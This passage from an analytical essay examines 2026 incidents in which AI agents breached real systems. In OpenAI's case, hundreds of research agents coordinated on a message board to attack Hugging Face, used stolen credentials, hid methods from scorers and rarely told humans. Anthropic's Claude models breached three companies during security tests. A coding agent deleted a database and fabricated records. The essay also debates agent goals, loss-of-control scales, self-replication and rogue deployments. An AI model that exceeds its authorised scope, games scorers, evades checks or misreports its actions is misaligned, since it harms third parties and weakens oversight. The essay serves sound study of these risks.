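About 60 of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or records of other attempts. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on agents trying to find or steal solutions. The two accounts are similar, because a record of another attempt might reveal both a solution and how it was scored. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully, so the order of the motives is more reliable than the exact numbers.

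The agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found many statements acknowledging this and no case in which an agent decided that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and gave its reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

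Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but continued to use stolen credentials. In a third case, an agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and consulted the board first. It dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security). The agents could therefore foresee that an action might be wrong and decide against it, but most did not apply this judgement to the attack itself.

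Agents were even less likely to tell a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered reporting what others were doing, less than 0.5% of the total, and none of them did it. Some thought it was not their job, and some saw no way to contact anybody. Others treated the message board as the proper authority and reported their concerns there. This is hard to attribute to a lack of ability. Agents that could reach Hugging Face's servers might at least have looked for a way to send a warning, but the ones that raised the problem did not look.

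The agents seem to have had little interest in hiding from people. They mostly tried to conceal their actions from the automated scorer, or from security systems that blocked their next step. There were some exceptions. For example, one agent gave malicious code a harmless description, and another considered keeping a method to itself because, if many agents used it, somebody might fix the weakness. This was a plausible prediction about the indirect effects of posting a message, though the investigators doubted that a fix could have come quickly enough to matter.

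OpenAI later tested how much the conditions had influenced the models. Its research agents had run with brief, generic instructions, while its commercial versions have standing instructions to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, using the commercial scaffolding and instructions could reduce attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of their previous rate. OpenAI changed both at once, so the experiments do not show which mattered more. But the result resembles the shutdown tests, in which a few sentences changed the behaviour of models that had already understood the warning.

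### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI first disclosed its role in the breach on 21 July, which led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Kumari's *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests* reports that this happened in six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed.

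Claude's task in the tests was to find a flag in a fictional company's network. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the prompt described Claude as having no Internet access but set no limits on where it could look. A configuration error had left the test machines connected, so Claude could reach the Internet without breaking out of anything. Unlike the agents in ExploitGym, it was not told to use only one route.

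In the most serious incident, the fictional company had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Opus 4.7 could not reach its simulated target, so it found the real company and broke into its systems. It gained access to several hundred rows of data. Kumari writes that in two of these runs, the model noticed that the target looked genuine but decided it must still be part of the exercise.

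A model that trusts its prompt could easily make this mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it starts out 99% sure that the prompt is right and everything it can reach is simulated. It then finds details on a website that are 50 times as likely on a real site as on a simulated one. The probability that the site is real becomes:

P(real | details) = (0.01 × 50) / (0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.34

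Given what it knew, the model would still be right to think the site was probably simulated. But a one-in-three chance of attacking a real company should be enough to make it stop and ask. A false belief about its surroundings therefore explains only part of such an attack, which also depends on how much weight the model gives to the possibility that it is wrong.

In two of the Opus 4.7 runs, the model recognized that the company was real but concluded that the testers had included it deliberately, so it wrongly believed it had permission to attack. Anthropic calls this incident the only case in which a model continued an attack after judging that its surroundings were probably real.

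Mythos 5 made its mistake in the second incident. It correctly predicted that machines would install its malicious software package, but the machines belonged to people who had nothing to do with the test. It had found a document telling the fictional company's new employees to install a package that did not exist, so it published a malicious one under that name on a public site, expecting the company's systems to download it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 tried several ways to get the phone number and email address it needed to open an account, and that 15 real systems ran the package before the site removed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 then used the company's credentials to get further into its systems.

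Anthropic says its models mostly mistook real systems for simulated ones, acting while "holding a false belief about whether the environment was real", as quoted in Financial Express' *How Anthropic's Claude AI 'gained unauthorised access' to 3 organisations*. Anthropic was judging its own models, and this explanation is less damaging to them than deliberate disobedience would be, but the company also volunteered that there was an exception. The explanation doesn't fit the Hugging Face breach, because many of OpenAI's agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and at least one called what it saw a real security breach.

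In the third incident, an internal research model also reached a real organisation's systems, but according to Financial Express it stopped once it recognised where it was. Opus 4.7 had carried on in some of its runs despite at least suspecting that it was in a real organisation's systems.

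## The dispute over whether the agents of 2026 had goals

After the reports of August 2026 on the Hugging Face breach, people still disagreed about what kind of event it was. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold it as the rise and fall of three AI civilisations, while many security specialists saw an ordinary failure to isolate software. The writer Venkatesh Rao describes both views in an AI-assisted essay and argues that each misses something. He thinks the agents clearly planned for themselves and to some extent organised themselves, but that nobody has shown they invented a final goal of their own. Whether they did matters for premise 3, which holds that a meaningful escape requires the system to have such goals.

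### The case against attributing goals

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, denies that the models had autonomy or intent. She thinks that idea benefits OpenAI because it makes the models look unstoppable and excuses the company for neglecting basic engineering that would have prevented the breach.

In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, Eryk Salvaggio explains how the agents could behave this way without having a mind or wanting anything. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to write the kind of text that has led to correct answers before. Words like "perhaps" keep the text going in new directions, while words like "nope" close it off. An early note in the breach suggested that perhaps the answer was online. On Salvaggio's account, the word "perhaps" made an Internet search a likely continuation.

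Salvaggio also objects to treating the 1,200 agents as independent systems, since nearly all were copies of one model. Copies of a model can all make the same mistake, and the agents' shared false belief about the scorer fits this description well.

The mathematician Ann Dooms, writing for the VUB, a university in Brussels, traces the breach to the way OpenAI scored its agents. She says the agents could improve their scores through unwanted actions without anyone noticing, and that this required no malicious intentions. Her explanation fits the earlier training runs, in which agents earned rewards by cheating. It fits the breach less well, because the agents could already have passed without attacking Hugging Face. Explaining the breach requires both the reward and the agents' false belief about the scorer.

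Other sceptics deny only that the agents chose their own goal. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus took some comfort in the thought that the system had not developed a motive and was "just trying to cheat on a test". But cheating on a test is a goal in the ordinary sense. Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, told Scientific American that the breach illustrates the problem of misspecified goals, a description that assumes the agents had goals.

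In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, Newport argues that no agent went rogue, because these systems are designed to get around restrictions and hack into servers. They are designed to have those skills, but Newport overlooks the test's instructions, which allowed each agent to attack only one target through one named flaw.

### The case for attributing goals

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander responds to the claim that the AI was only doing what it was told. He writes that misalignment, in which an AI system's goals differ from what its developers intended, was always going to look like this. In the best-known thought experiment, somebody tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the world into paperclips.

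Alexander accepts that early language models mostly imitated people and could not carry out complex tasks. But companies then trained them on coding, hacking and games, where success earns a reward. He expects such training to make a model "want" to finish its current task, to repeat whatever has helped before, and to gain abilities that would help with any task.

But repeating what has helped in the past may be only a habit. Alexander himself gives the example of GPT-5.1, which silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1 in about 5% of unrelated queries, apparently because training had rewarded using the calculator. The sum was useless, so an observer would predict this behaviour better from the habit than from a goal.

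Alexander wrote in July, when people assumed that the agents wanted the answer key, and he also assumed that no instruction ruled out their methods. The August reports showed that he was wrong about the instructions and that most of the agents mainly wanted information about the scorer. His account of training is compatible with both findings, but it does not explain as easily why agents spent so much effort on one another's tasks.

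In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke argues that thinking of the agents as broadly human-like helps predict what they will do. When the chess program Stockfish makes a move, "it is trying to protect its king" is a more useful explanation than "it is multiplying numbers", although both are true. People likewise say that Amazon wants something without supposing that the company has feelings. Goedecke argues that people who see the agents as human-like will expect them to cooperate, form hierarchies, argue and make sacrifices, while people who see them as mere programs need a new explanation for each of these.

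Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, also refers to the agents' motives and goals. She wrote that she had expected to find agents stealing answers and was surprised by how willing they were to help their peers at their own expense. She considers the breach far more serious than the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, because the agents had more ambitious goals and so many agents worked together.

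### Prediction, role-play and agency without intelligence

Goedecke borrows his argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. To use it, we assume that a system is rational, work out its goals and what it ought to believe given what it has been exposed to, and predict that it will do whatever would achieve those goals if its beliefs were true. Dennett contrasted this with predicting a system's behaviour from its design or from the physics of its parts. Goedecke presents the stance as a choice to treat something as if it had intentions, but Dennett held that a system really does have beliefs and goals if the stance reliably predicts its behaviour in detail.

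The stance works well for predicting how the agents acted on their mistaken belief about the scorer. A forecaster who knew how the scorer worked, but not what the agents had read, would have expected them to submit the calculated flag and stop. A forecaster who knew that they wanted to pass and had read about a check on how they obtained the flag would have expected them to hide how they got it, as many of them tried to do.

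The AI researcher Murray Shanahan suggests thinking of a language model as playing a role. He gives the example of a game of twenty questions in which the model answers questions about an object it has supposedly chosen. When the player gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that also fits, because it had never settled on one. Shanahan argues that a model similarly does not commit to being one character, and keeps producing text that would suit any character compatible with the conversation so far.

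Role-play could explain features of the breach that look odd in a plan for passing a test. The agents' messages read like those of a crew on a dangerous mission, with sacrifices, vetoes and orders to go. Rao relays a case from OpenAI's report in which an agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. An agent playing a member of a crew would act on such a signal, whereas one determined to attack would not have needed it and one determined to respect its limits would have asked who had the authority to give it.

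Even if the agents were only playing characters, they could still do harm, because their commands ran on real servers. Shanahan himself warns that a model playing a character with a survival instinct could do as much harm as a person who had one. The character also has goals, and anyone who wants to predict the agent's next command has to know what they are.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi separates action from thought more completely, describing AI as agency without intelligence. For him, an agent interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can adapt its behaviour to what happens. None of this requires understanding. A dishwasher cleans plates without knowing anything about them, and Floridi sees the success of AI as a further case of doing something well without being intelligent.

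If Floridi is right, someone can deny that the agents were intelligent and still expect them to break into a company. His thesis seems to describe less well how they did it. When the agents studied the resets, they dropped a theory that the evidence contradicted and designed a test to decide between others. Floridi could call this adaptation rather than intelligence, but then the difference matters very little for control.

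### Testing the readings on the record

A system with a goal should change its methods when one fails, and give up a method that no longer seems likely to help. The agents often changed methods. Wijk and colleagues describe how, on 10 July, agents tried to open Hugging Face accounts and asked for access to private datasets. A few requests succeeded, others got no reply, and Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. The agents looked for ways round each obstacle, and early the next morning one of them found that it could upload a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's server hand over unrelated data. Hundreds of agents then switched to that method.

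In Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth says instead that agents follow their code as water runs down a slope. Water can flow around obstacles, but it never climbs a hill to reach a lower valley on the other side. The agents did something like climbing the hill when they spent hours building shared tools and monitoring systems that brought no immediate benefit. Training may have completely shaped this behaviour, but that doesn't show that the behaviour has no goal, just as hungry animals are looking for food even though natural selection explains their hunger.

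The evidence that the agents gave up the attack once it had stopped being useful is weak. Activity did fall sharply on 12 July, after the attack had revealed little about the scorer. But at about 01:30 that day a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all 11 that the investigators had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended these runs. The organiser seemed to lose interest in the attack, but this is weak evidence too, because its record ends soon afterwards. By 13 July, other agents had gone back to attacking OpenAI's internal package service, as one would expect if Hugging Face had been only a means to an end. But Hugging Face was also shutting them out that day, which may explain the change.

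The simplest goal to attribute to the agents, "maximise my own score", doesn't explain why some volunteered for risky experiments. An agent that cares only about its own score will refuse to volunteer if it has any chance of passing. If it thinks it has none, as several volunteers did, it loses nothing by volunteering but still has no reason to do it. The agents that left scripts behind to report on the scorer also took a risk for information they could never use, and one of them described this as altruistic.

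The goal "maximise the number of agents that pass" fits better, but it doesn't fit every case. An agent called KAM1196A promised to crash its own target program for an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent reminded it of its promise and argued that the result would save hundreds. KAM1196A wrote that it was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, weighed this against fairness and the value to others, and decided to go ahead. The investigators could not confirm that it crashed the program. It seems to have given weight to its own task and the group's, and perhaps to keeping its word.

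Nobody had told the agents to help each other with their tests. If they sought to help for its own sake, helping is the best candidate in the record for a goal that no person assigned. But they may instead have treated one another's requests as instructions, which their training could have encouraged, or they may have been playing the part of a loyal teammate. Sol also tended to side with the agents whose transcripts it read, which may have made them look more generous than they were.

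The agents' uniformity counts against Goedecke's broader claim that they were human-like. In a group of several hundred people, some would let the others do the work. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any agents doing this, and found that explicit trades of favours were rare. Some people would also have thought of telling a manager, but hardly any of the agents did. Salvaggio's point about copies explains this uniformity better, because copies of one model are likely to share habits. The agents could have had goals without being much like people, just as Stockfish tries to protect its king without resembling a human player.

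All these explanations came after the event, when it is easy to choose a goal that fits what happened. Rao complains that some commentators counted both the agents' correct inferences and their mistakes as evidence of sophisticated reasoning. He proposes experiments in which the theories would make different predictions. Researchers could remove the social language from the agents' messages but keep the facts, or describe the other agents as competitors. If the agents then stopped volunteering, role-play or the wording would be the likelier explanation, but if they continued, a stable inclination to help would be. Researchers could also change what the agents believe about the scorer without changing the scorer. Agents that want to pass should stop investigating the scorer if they believe the calculated flag is enough.

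### Whether the agents knew, and whether they felt anything

In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) wrote on 29 July that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. She cited a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who had noticed that the agent always ran destructive cloud commands in a mode that only simulates them. This suggests caution, but it is poor evidence of ignorance, because a system that did not recognize a command as destructive would have no reason to simulate it first. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues described a month later, many agents had noted that the attack was out of scope, which contradicts Forlini's account.

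Brangham and Norris interviewed Marcus in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* after those findings came out. He said that the agents don't really comprehend what they are doing, so nobody can simply tell them not to steal credentials and expect them to understand. He also read out an agent's statement that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". The agent applied those words to its situation correctly, although Marcus could say that it produced them without grasping them. The agent that refused to take part had acted on a similar judgement.

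Knowing in this sense does not require feeling. One agent greeted its discovery of the message board with "OH MY GOD!", and Patel wrote of excitement and delight. Rao replies that the words show only that the system represented the discovery in the language of excitement. Olson (2026) warns in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that words like "wanting" and "understanding" can bring in unnoticed assumptions about sentience. The warning is sound, and Seth's objection to Patel is much more persuasive about feelings than about goals.

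Goedecke accepts that an agent can want something, in his sense, without being conscious. Hamlet wants justice, although he consists of words on a page. Goedecke adds that nobody knows whether machines can be conscious, and no argument about the breach depends on the answer. The agents' commands would have had the same effects on Hugging Face's servers whether or not the agents felt anything. If they did feel something, that would matter for how people ought to treat them, but a security team could not use it to predict what they would do next.

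### Who is to blame

Khlaaf worries that talk of intent lets OpenAI avoid blame. The worry is understandable, because calling the agents rogue invites people to divide the blame as they would between a burglar and a shopkeeper who left the door unlocked. Most of the blame falls on the burglar because he chose to steal. But he can take on part of the shopkeeper's blame only because he can be held accountable. Nobody can fine an AI agent or send it to prison, and it has no money to compensate the victim.

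Floridi draws a similar distinction between being the source of an action and being responsible for it. A rescue dog that finds a buried skier is the source of something good, though we do not hold it morally responsible. Likewise, an AI agent can be the source of an attack while the people who built and ran it are responsible.

People have goals, but the organisation they work for can still be responsible for what they do. Goedecke imagines a group of overenthusiastic OpenAI interns hacking Hugging Face as part of their project. Everybody would blame OpenAI without first needing proof that interns have no intentions. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* likewise argues that AI companies can be responsible for what their models do even though the companies do not fully control them. Khlaaf, Salvaggio, Marcus and Goedecke disagree about the agents' goals, but all hold OpenAI responsible.

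Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) barely mentions goals, though it does not deny that the agents had them. It applies an idea the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Perrow argued that complex technological systems will sometimes fail in ways that even flawless management could not prevent, so this reading may offer OpenAI a better excuse. The article compares the breach to the Morris worm, which led the United States to set up its first computer emergency response team, and recommends building similar institutions for AI agents instead of banning risky experiments.

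Khlaaf says that basic engineering would have prevented the breach, which is wrong if the breach was unavoidable in Perrow's sense. The sequence of events favours Khlaaf. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent had gained administrator access to the internal package service on 26 June, and agents were already using the service to exchange messages. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some of its tests and installed a fresh copy of the service, which erased the messages. On 7 July, it approved new tests with tens of thousands of agents, and within a day some of them were exchanging messages through the service again. Perrow may be right that something would eventually have gone wrong somewhere, but this failure came shortly after a very similar one.

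Attributing goals to the agents makes OpenAI's position worse. The company had trained its research model to be highly persistent, so it had reason to expect the model to look for ways round obstacles. It therefore needed stronger safeguards than it would for a model that might only get past an obstacle by accident. Marcus's main practical complaint, that OpenAI should have had a system watching for statements like the one he read out, also relies on the intentional stance. Such a monitor is useful only if an agent that writes about attacking a company is likely to attack it.

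## Which failures need which kind of understanding

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could predict what a command would do to a server, but for days they were wrong about how OpenAI scored them. A simple yes or no can't describe how well they understood cause and effect, so it is more useful to ask which failures each kind of understanding makes possible. Answering that also requires a way to compare failures, because some definitions of loss of control cover both a deleted database and human extinction.

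### Two scales of severity

Researchers at Apollo Research compare failures by their cost. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, describe each failure by its severity and its persistence. Severity is how many people it affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to keep the AI system from doing more harm and to halt the harmful process it has already started. From 130 works, they collected 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were specific enough for them to estimate a cost. They converted each cost into a score:

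score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $550 trillion, roughly their figure for human extinction, scores 100. They set a threshold at $1.4 billion, which scores 62, because that is the inflation-adjusted loss at which the US Department of Homeland Security counts a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. Knight Capital's loss of $460 million scores 59, only three points below the threshold, but the loss would have had to triple to reach it.

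Stix and colleagues call a failure below the line a Deviation, which they do not count as loss of control. One of their examples is an agent that made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, but people eventually contain it. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, work at hospitals and ports slows drastically, and people have to take the systems offline to recover. Strict loss of control permanently affects all of humanity, as extinction would. Eight of the 12 scenarios are Bounded and four are Strict. Hugging Face shut the agents out within days, so unless the breach cost more than $1.4 billion, it was a Deviation.

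Both axes use the same cost estimate, so all 12 scenarios lie on a single line. This method cannot represent a failure that is expensive but brief, like Knight's, or one that has cost nothing so far but that nobody can end, such as a copied model running unnoticed on a stranger's computers.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) grades warning signs instead of costs. Its Loss of Control Risk Schema uses seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, gradual drift away from trained behaviour, and pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The levels, slightly simplified, are:

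- **Level 0:** no signs anywhere.
- **Level 1:** signs only in research and controlled tests.
- **Level 2:** isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator.
- **Level 3:** repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators together, or signs that are becoming more frequent or sophisticated.
- **Level 4:** widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.
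- **Level 5:** control has broken down, corrections do not work, and people are suffering harm on a large scale.

The two scales can rate the same event very differently. In 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database although its user had told it to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Stix and colleagues class this as a Deviation. IST finds deception, self-preservation and scheming in it. Three indicators in one case are among IST's criteria for Level 4, which it labels "severe", but IST gave the incident no level and described it as seemingly minor. IST's levels make more sense as a description of how AI systems are behaving overall than as grades for single events.

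IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) nevertheless places the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI at Level 2, because the agents reached real systems and every incident involved acquiring resources without permission. Level 2 seems too low by IST's own criteria. In AISI's case, where a Mythos 5 agent invented identities to pressure a maintainer, IST finds three indicators together, and two are enough for Level 3. IST also notes that earlier OpenAI models had met the same sandbox obstacle and given up, which suggests that the behaviour is becoming more sophisticated. It counts the incidents as having "manifested in deployment", which weakens the possible reply that the agents were being tested and not in ordinary use. IST made this assessment on 6 August, before the detailed reports on the Hugging Face breach came out.

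Neither scale measures how much a system understands. Stix and colleagues allow that loss of control can begin with a "pure malfunction", in which the system's goals are not the cause. IST's indicators range from drift, which requires no causal understanding, to manipulation, which usually depends on predicting how someone will react.

### Four degrees of understanding

The following table sorts failures by the least understanding a system needs to cause them. It is this report's own synthesis of the cases, not an established scale, and the boundaries between rows are rough.

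| What the system understands | Failures this makes possible | Case | What would end the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Repeating a harmful action faster than people can respond | Slammer; Knight Capital's router | Blocking its one method or switching it off |
| Learned regularities: what usually worked in training | Competently pursuing the wrong thing after conditions change | The agent that kept going to the coin's usual place | Taking away the conditions it relies on, or retraining it |
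| Local cause and effect in software | Finding a new route when defenders close the old one | The Hugging Face breach | Stopping all the running agents and revoking all their access |
| How people and institutions would respond | Winning approval, misleading investigators, keeping hold of money and computers | Only in part: the Mythos 5 agent that invented identities | Independent checks that do not rely on anything the system controls, and a coordinated response |

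In the first two rows, defenders can find a remedy and expect it to keep working, as they did with the worms. A system in the third row can replace a method that has stopped working, so defenders have to close every route it could find or stop the system itself. In the fourth row, the system can also take the defenders' next move into account. The predictions that the last two rows require have the same form but concern different things:

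P(server gives access | do(command))

P(people intervene | do(action))

A system could estimate the first well from error messages and a few experiments. The second is harder to learn by trial and error, because people may respond days later, respond differently the next time, or end the run before the system can learn from their response.

How much damage a system does depends largely on what people have connected it to, so the rows do not rank failures by harm. Slammer had no understanding, yet it disrupted an emergency call centre. A program in the first row that ran part of a power grid could easily do more harm than an agent in the fourth row with no access to anything. Understanding has more effect on how hard a system is to stop. In Apollo's terms, it mainly raises persistence.

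One incident can also belong in two rows. The coding agent may have deleted the database out of a habit that had worked in training. IST thinks it then created the fake records because it recognised that people would intervene if they saw the error, which would put that part of the incident in the fourth row. But an agent rewarded in training for making errors disappear might fill an empty database without thinking about people. Researchers could test this by repeating the situation and convincingly telling the agent that nobody will look at the records. If the agent was hiding its mistake from people, it would then have less reason to create fake records.

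### Where the Hugging Face breach belongs

The breach belongs in the third row. The agents' experiments showed that they understood a good deal about the software around them, but their attempts to avoid detection showed that they understood little about people.

Agents often made short-sighted attempts to evade automated checks, but they rarely reasoned about hiding from people. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that looked for a way to disguise a credential after a scanner rejected a file containing it.

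To get access to a private dataset, another agent chose to use a stolen credential from an account that looked well established, because it predicted that the dataset's owner would be more likely to approve the request. That prediction concerned only one decision by one person. The investigators caution that their search could have missed a few stronger examples. OpenAI's own search for severe deception was still under way and had found nothing notable.

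The end of the attack also suggests that the agents had not planned for a response. The day after many of the runs ended at once, Hugging Face revoked the remaining agents' access. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company hosting a sandbox that the agents had taken over to reach the Internet, and had them locked out of that too. One agent that lost its access concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered. Another found that its credential was no longer valid and posted this on the message board so that the others wouldn't bother trying it.

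The agents took data and code from Hugging Face, but *On the Loose* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that the models' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout. If everything else had failed, somebody could have found those computers and "pulled the plug".

To shut the agents down, somebody had to know which system to turn off. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but the two companies did not publicly attribute it to OpenAI's models until 21 July. The message board also outlasted the agents that built it. Wijk and colleagues found messages dated as late as 19 July, and a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the first group's method of signing messages. Agents had also gained administrator credentials for OpenAI's internal package service by 13 July, and the compromise of OpenAI's systems continued after that date.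 Stopping the agents would therefore not have been enough to prevent a repeat, because new agents could pick up the methods the old ones had left behind.

### What lasting independence would take

To outlast its operators' efforts to stop it, a system would need to run a copy of its weights on computers they do not control. It would also have to keep access to those computers, pay for them or avoid being noticed, and survive an investigation.

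UK AISI tests some of these skills with RepliBench, a set of sandboxed tasks that use simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible. AISI reports that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy a model onto new computers and keep access to them.

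The institute treats these tests mainly as a way to establish that a model can't replicate. A model that fails some of the tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but even a perfect score would not prove that it could, or that it would try without being told to. One reason is that the steps have to succeed one after another. If replication takes four steps and a model manages each 60% of the time, it will complete all four in 0.6⁴, or 13%, of its attempts. In ten attempts, though, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. A low success rate therefore offers much better protection when somebody notices the failures.

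Real institutions can also be harder to deal with than simulated ones. IST reports that Mythos 5 could not get the money for a phone number when opening an account for its malicious package, but got around this by using a free email provider.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from Palisade Research, reports a more recent test of the whole sequence, in which AI agents broke into other computers and set up working copies of a model, which then did the same. Once a system spreads like this, defenders have to disable every copy. If they had an independent 95% chance of finding each one, they would find all of 10 copies 60% of the time, but all of 100 copies only 0.6% of the time. In practice, the chances would not be independent, because copies of one system tend to leave similar traces. A method that finds one copy will often find the rest, as has happened with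 computer worms.

Agents might also evade control without leaving the company that runs them. METR investigated this in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, using access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it was plausible that the companies' own agents could launch a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents works autonomously without people's knowledge, and that they had a motive to do so. Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours podcast, states the finding more firmly than METR, writing that the models now have the means, motive and opportunity to do this at all four companies.

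METR did not think the agents could keep such a deployment going. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the newsletter secureainow, METR thought they lacked the strategic judgement and reliability to withstand a serious investigation. METR also warned that this could change within months, and mentioned the risk of collusion between AI systems.

About two months later, OpenAI's agents did something close to what METR had described. OpenAI had launched the agents, so the deployment was not wholly secret, but nobody had approved the message board or the attack. The breach is consistent with both of METR's judgements, since the agents organised themselves within hours and then handled the loss of their access badly. An agent may be able to start a rogue deployment with the understanding in the table's third row, but it probably needs the understanding in the fourth to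 sustain one against people who are looking for it.

### When others supply what a system lacks

The table describes each system as if it acted alone, but a group of agents can have abilities that none of its members has. PHASEONE10841, which started the message board, passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and far more time left. That agent then directed work by hundreds of others. No single agent had to remember everything or keep running until the end. Human carelessness can also make up for gaps in an AI system's understanding, so the system might cause a failure from a higher row than its own.

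Numbers help most when an agent has a small chance of success. Suppose that each of 700 agents has a 1% chance of finding a way through some defence, and that their attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ = 99.9%

If the agents can share what they find, they will all have the method soon afterwards. Testing only one agent would make this defence look much safer than it is.

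Adding more agents helps less when they all make the same mistake, as hundreds of them did about the scorer. The extra agents only put more effort into acting on the same false belief. A group that included different models, or a few people, might have corrected it. The breach therefore supports the objection for memory, persistence and luck, but it gives less reason to think that a group of agents can work out how institutions will respond if none of its members can.

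Carelessness is the more serious part of the objection, because it reduces the understanding that a failure requires. A system needs to understand only enough to get past the barriers people have left in place. In Anthropic's tests, a wrong setting had removed even the barrier to the Internet. IST finds that three conditions enabled all the summer's incidents: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the Internet. A person could also deliberately do the work in the fourth row, for example by renting computers for a copied model and dealing with anyone who asks about them.

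The sceptic can reply that defenders adapt too, and start with a much better understanding of people. Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely with its own AI-based defences. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive refused its code. Defenders also don't have to work out what an agent understands before they restrict it. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each system only the access and permissions its task requires, partly because researchers disagree about which capabilities would lead to loss of control. All three of IST's enabling conditions were also under human control.

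This is a good reply for organisations that are prepared. IST points out that Hugging Face was an unusual victim, since it is an AI company that uses AI to defend itself, and that similar intrusions elsewhere could have done more damage. IST also ran exercises in 2025 in which participants dealt with a loss of control at an AI laboratory, and these showed that existing monitoring and response methods lagged well behind the models' abilities. Gruetzemacher (2026) adds that very little research addresses what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. He proposes planning in advance how to contain the system and neutralise the threat, and making infrastructure and institutions more resilient in case containment fails. Such plans would be most useful against a system in the fourth row, because it would use the time defenders spent improvising to prepare for them.
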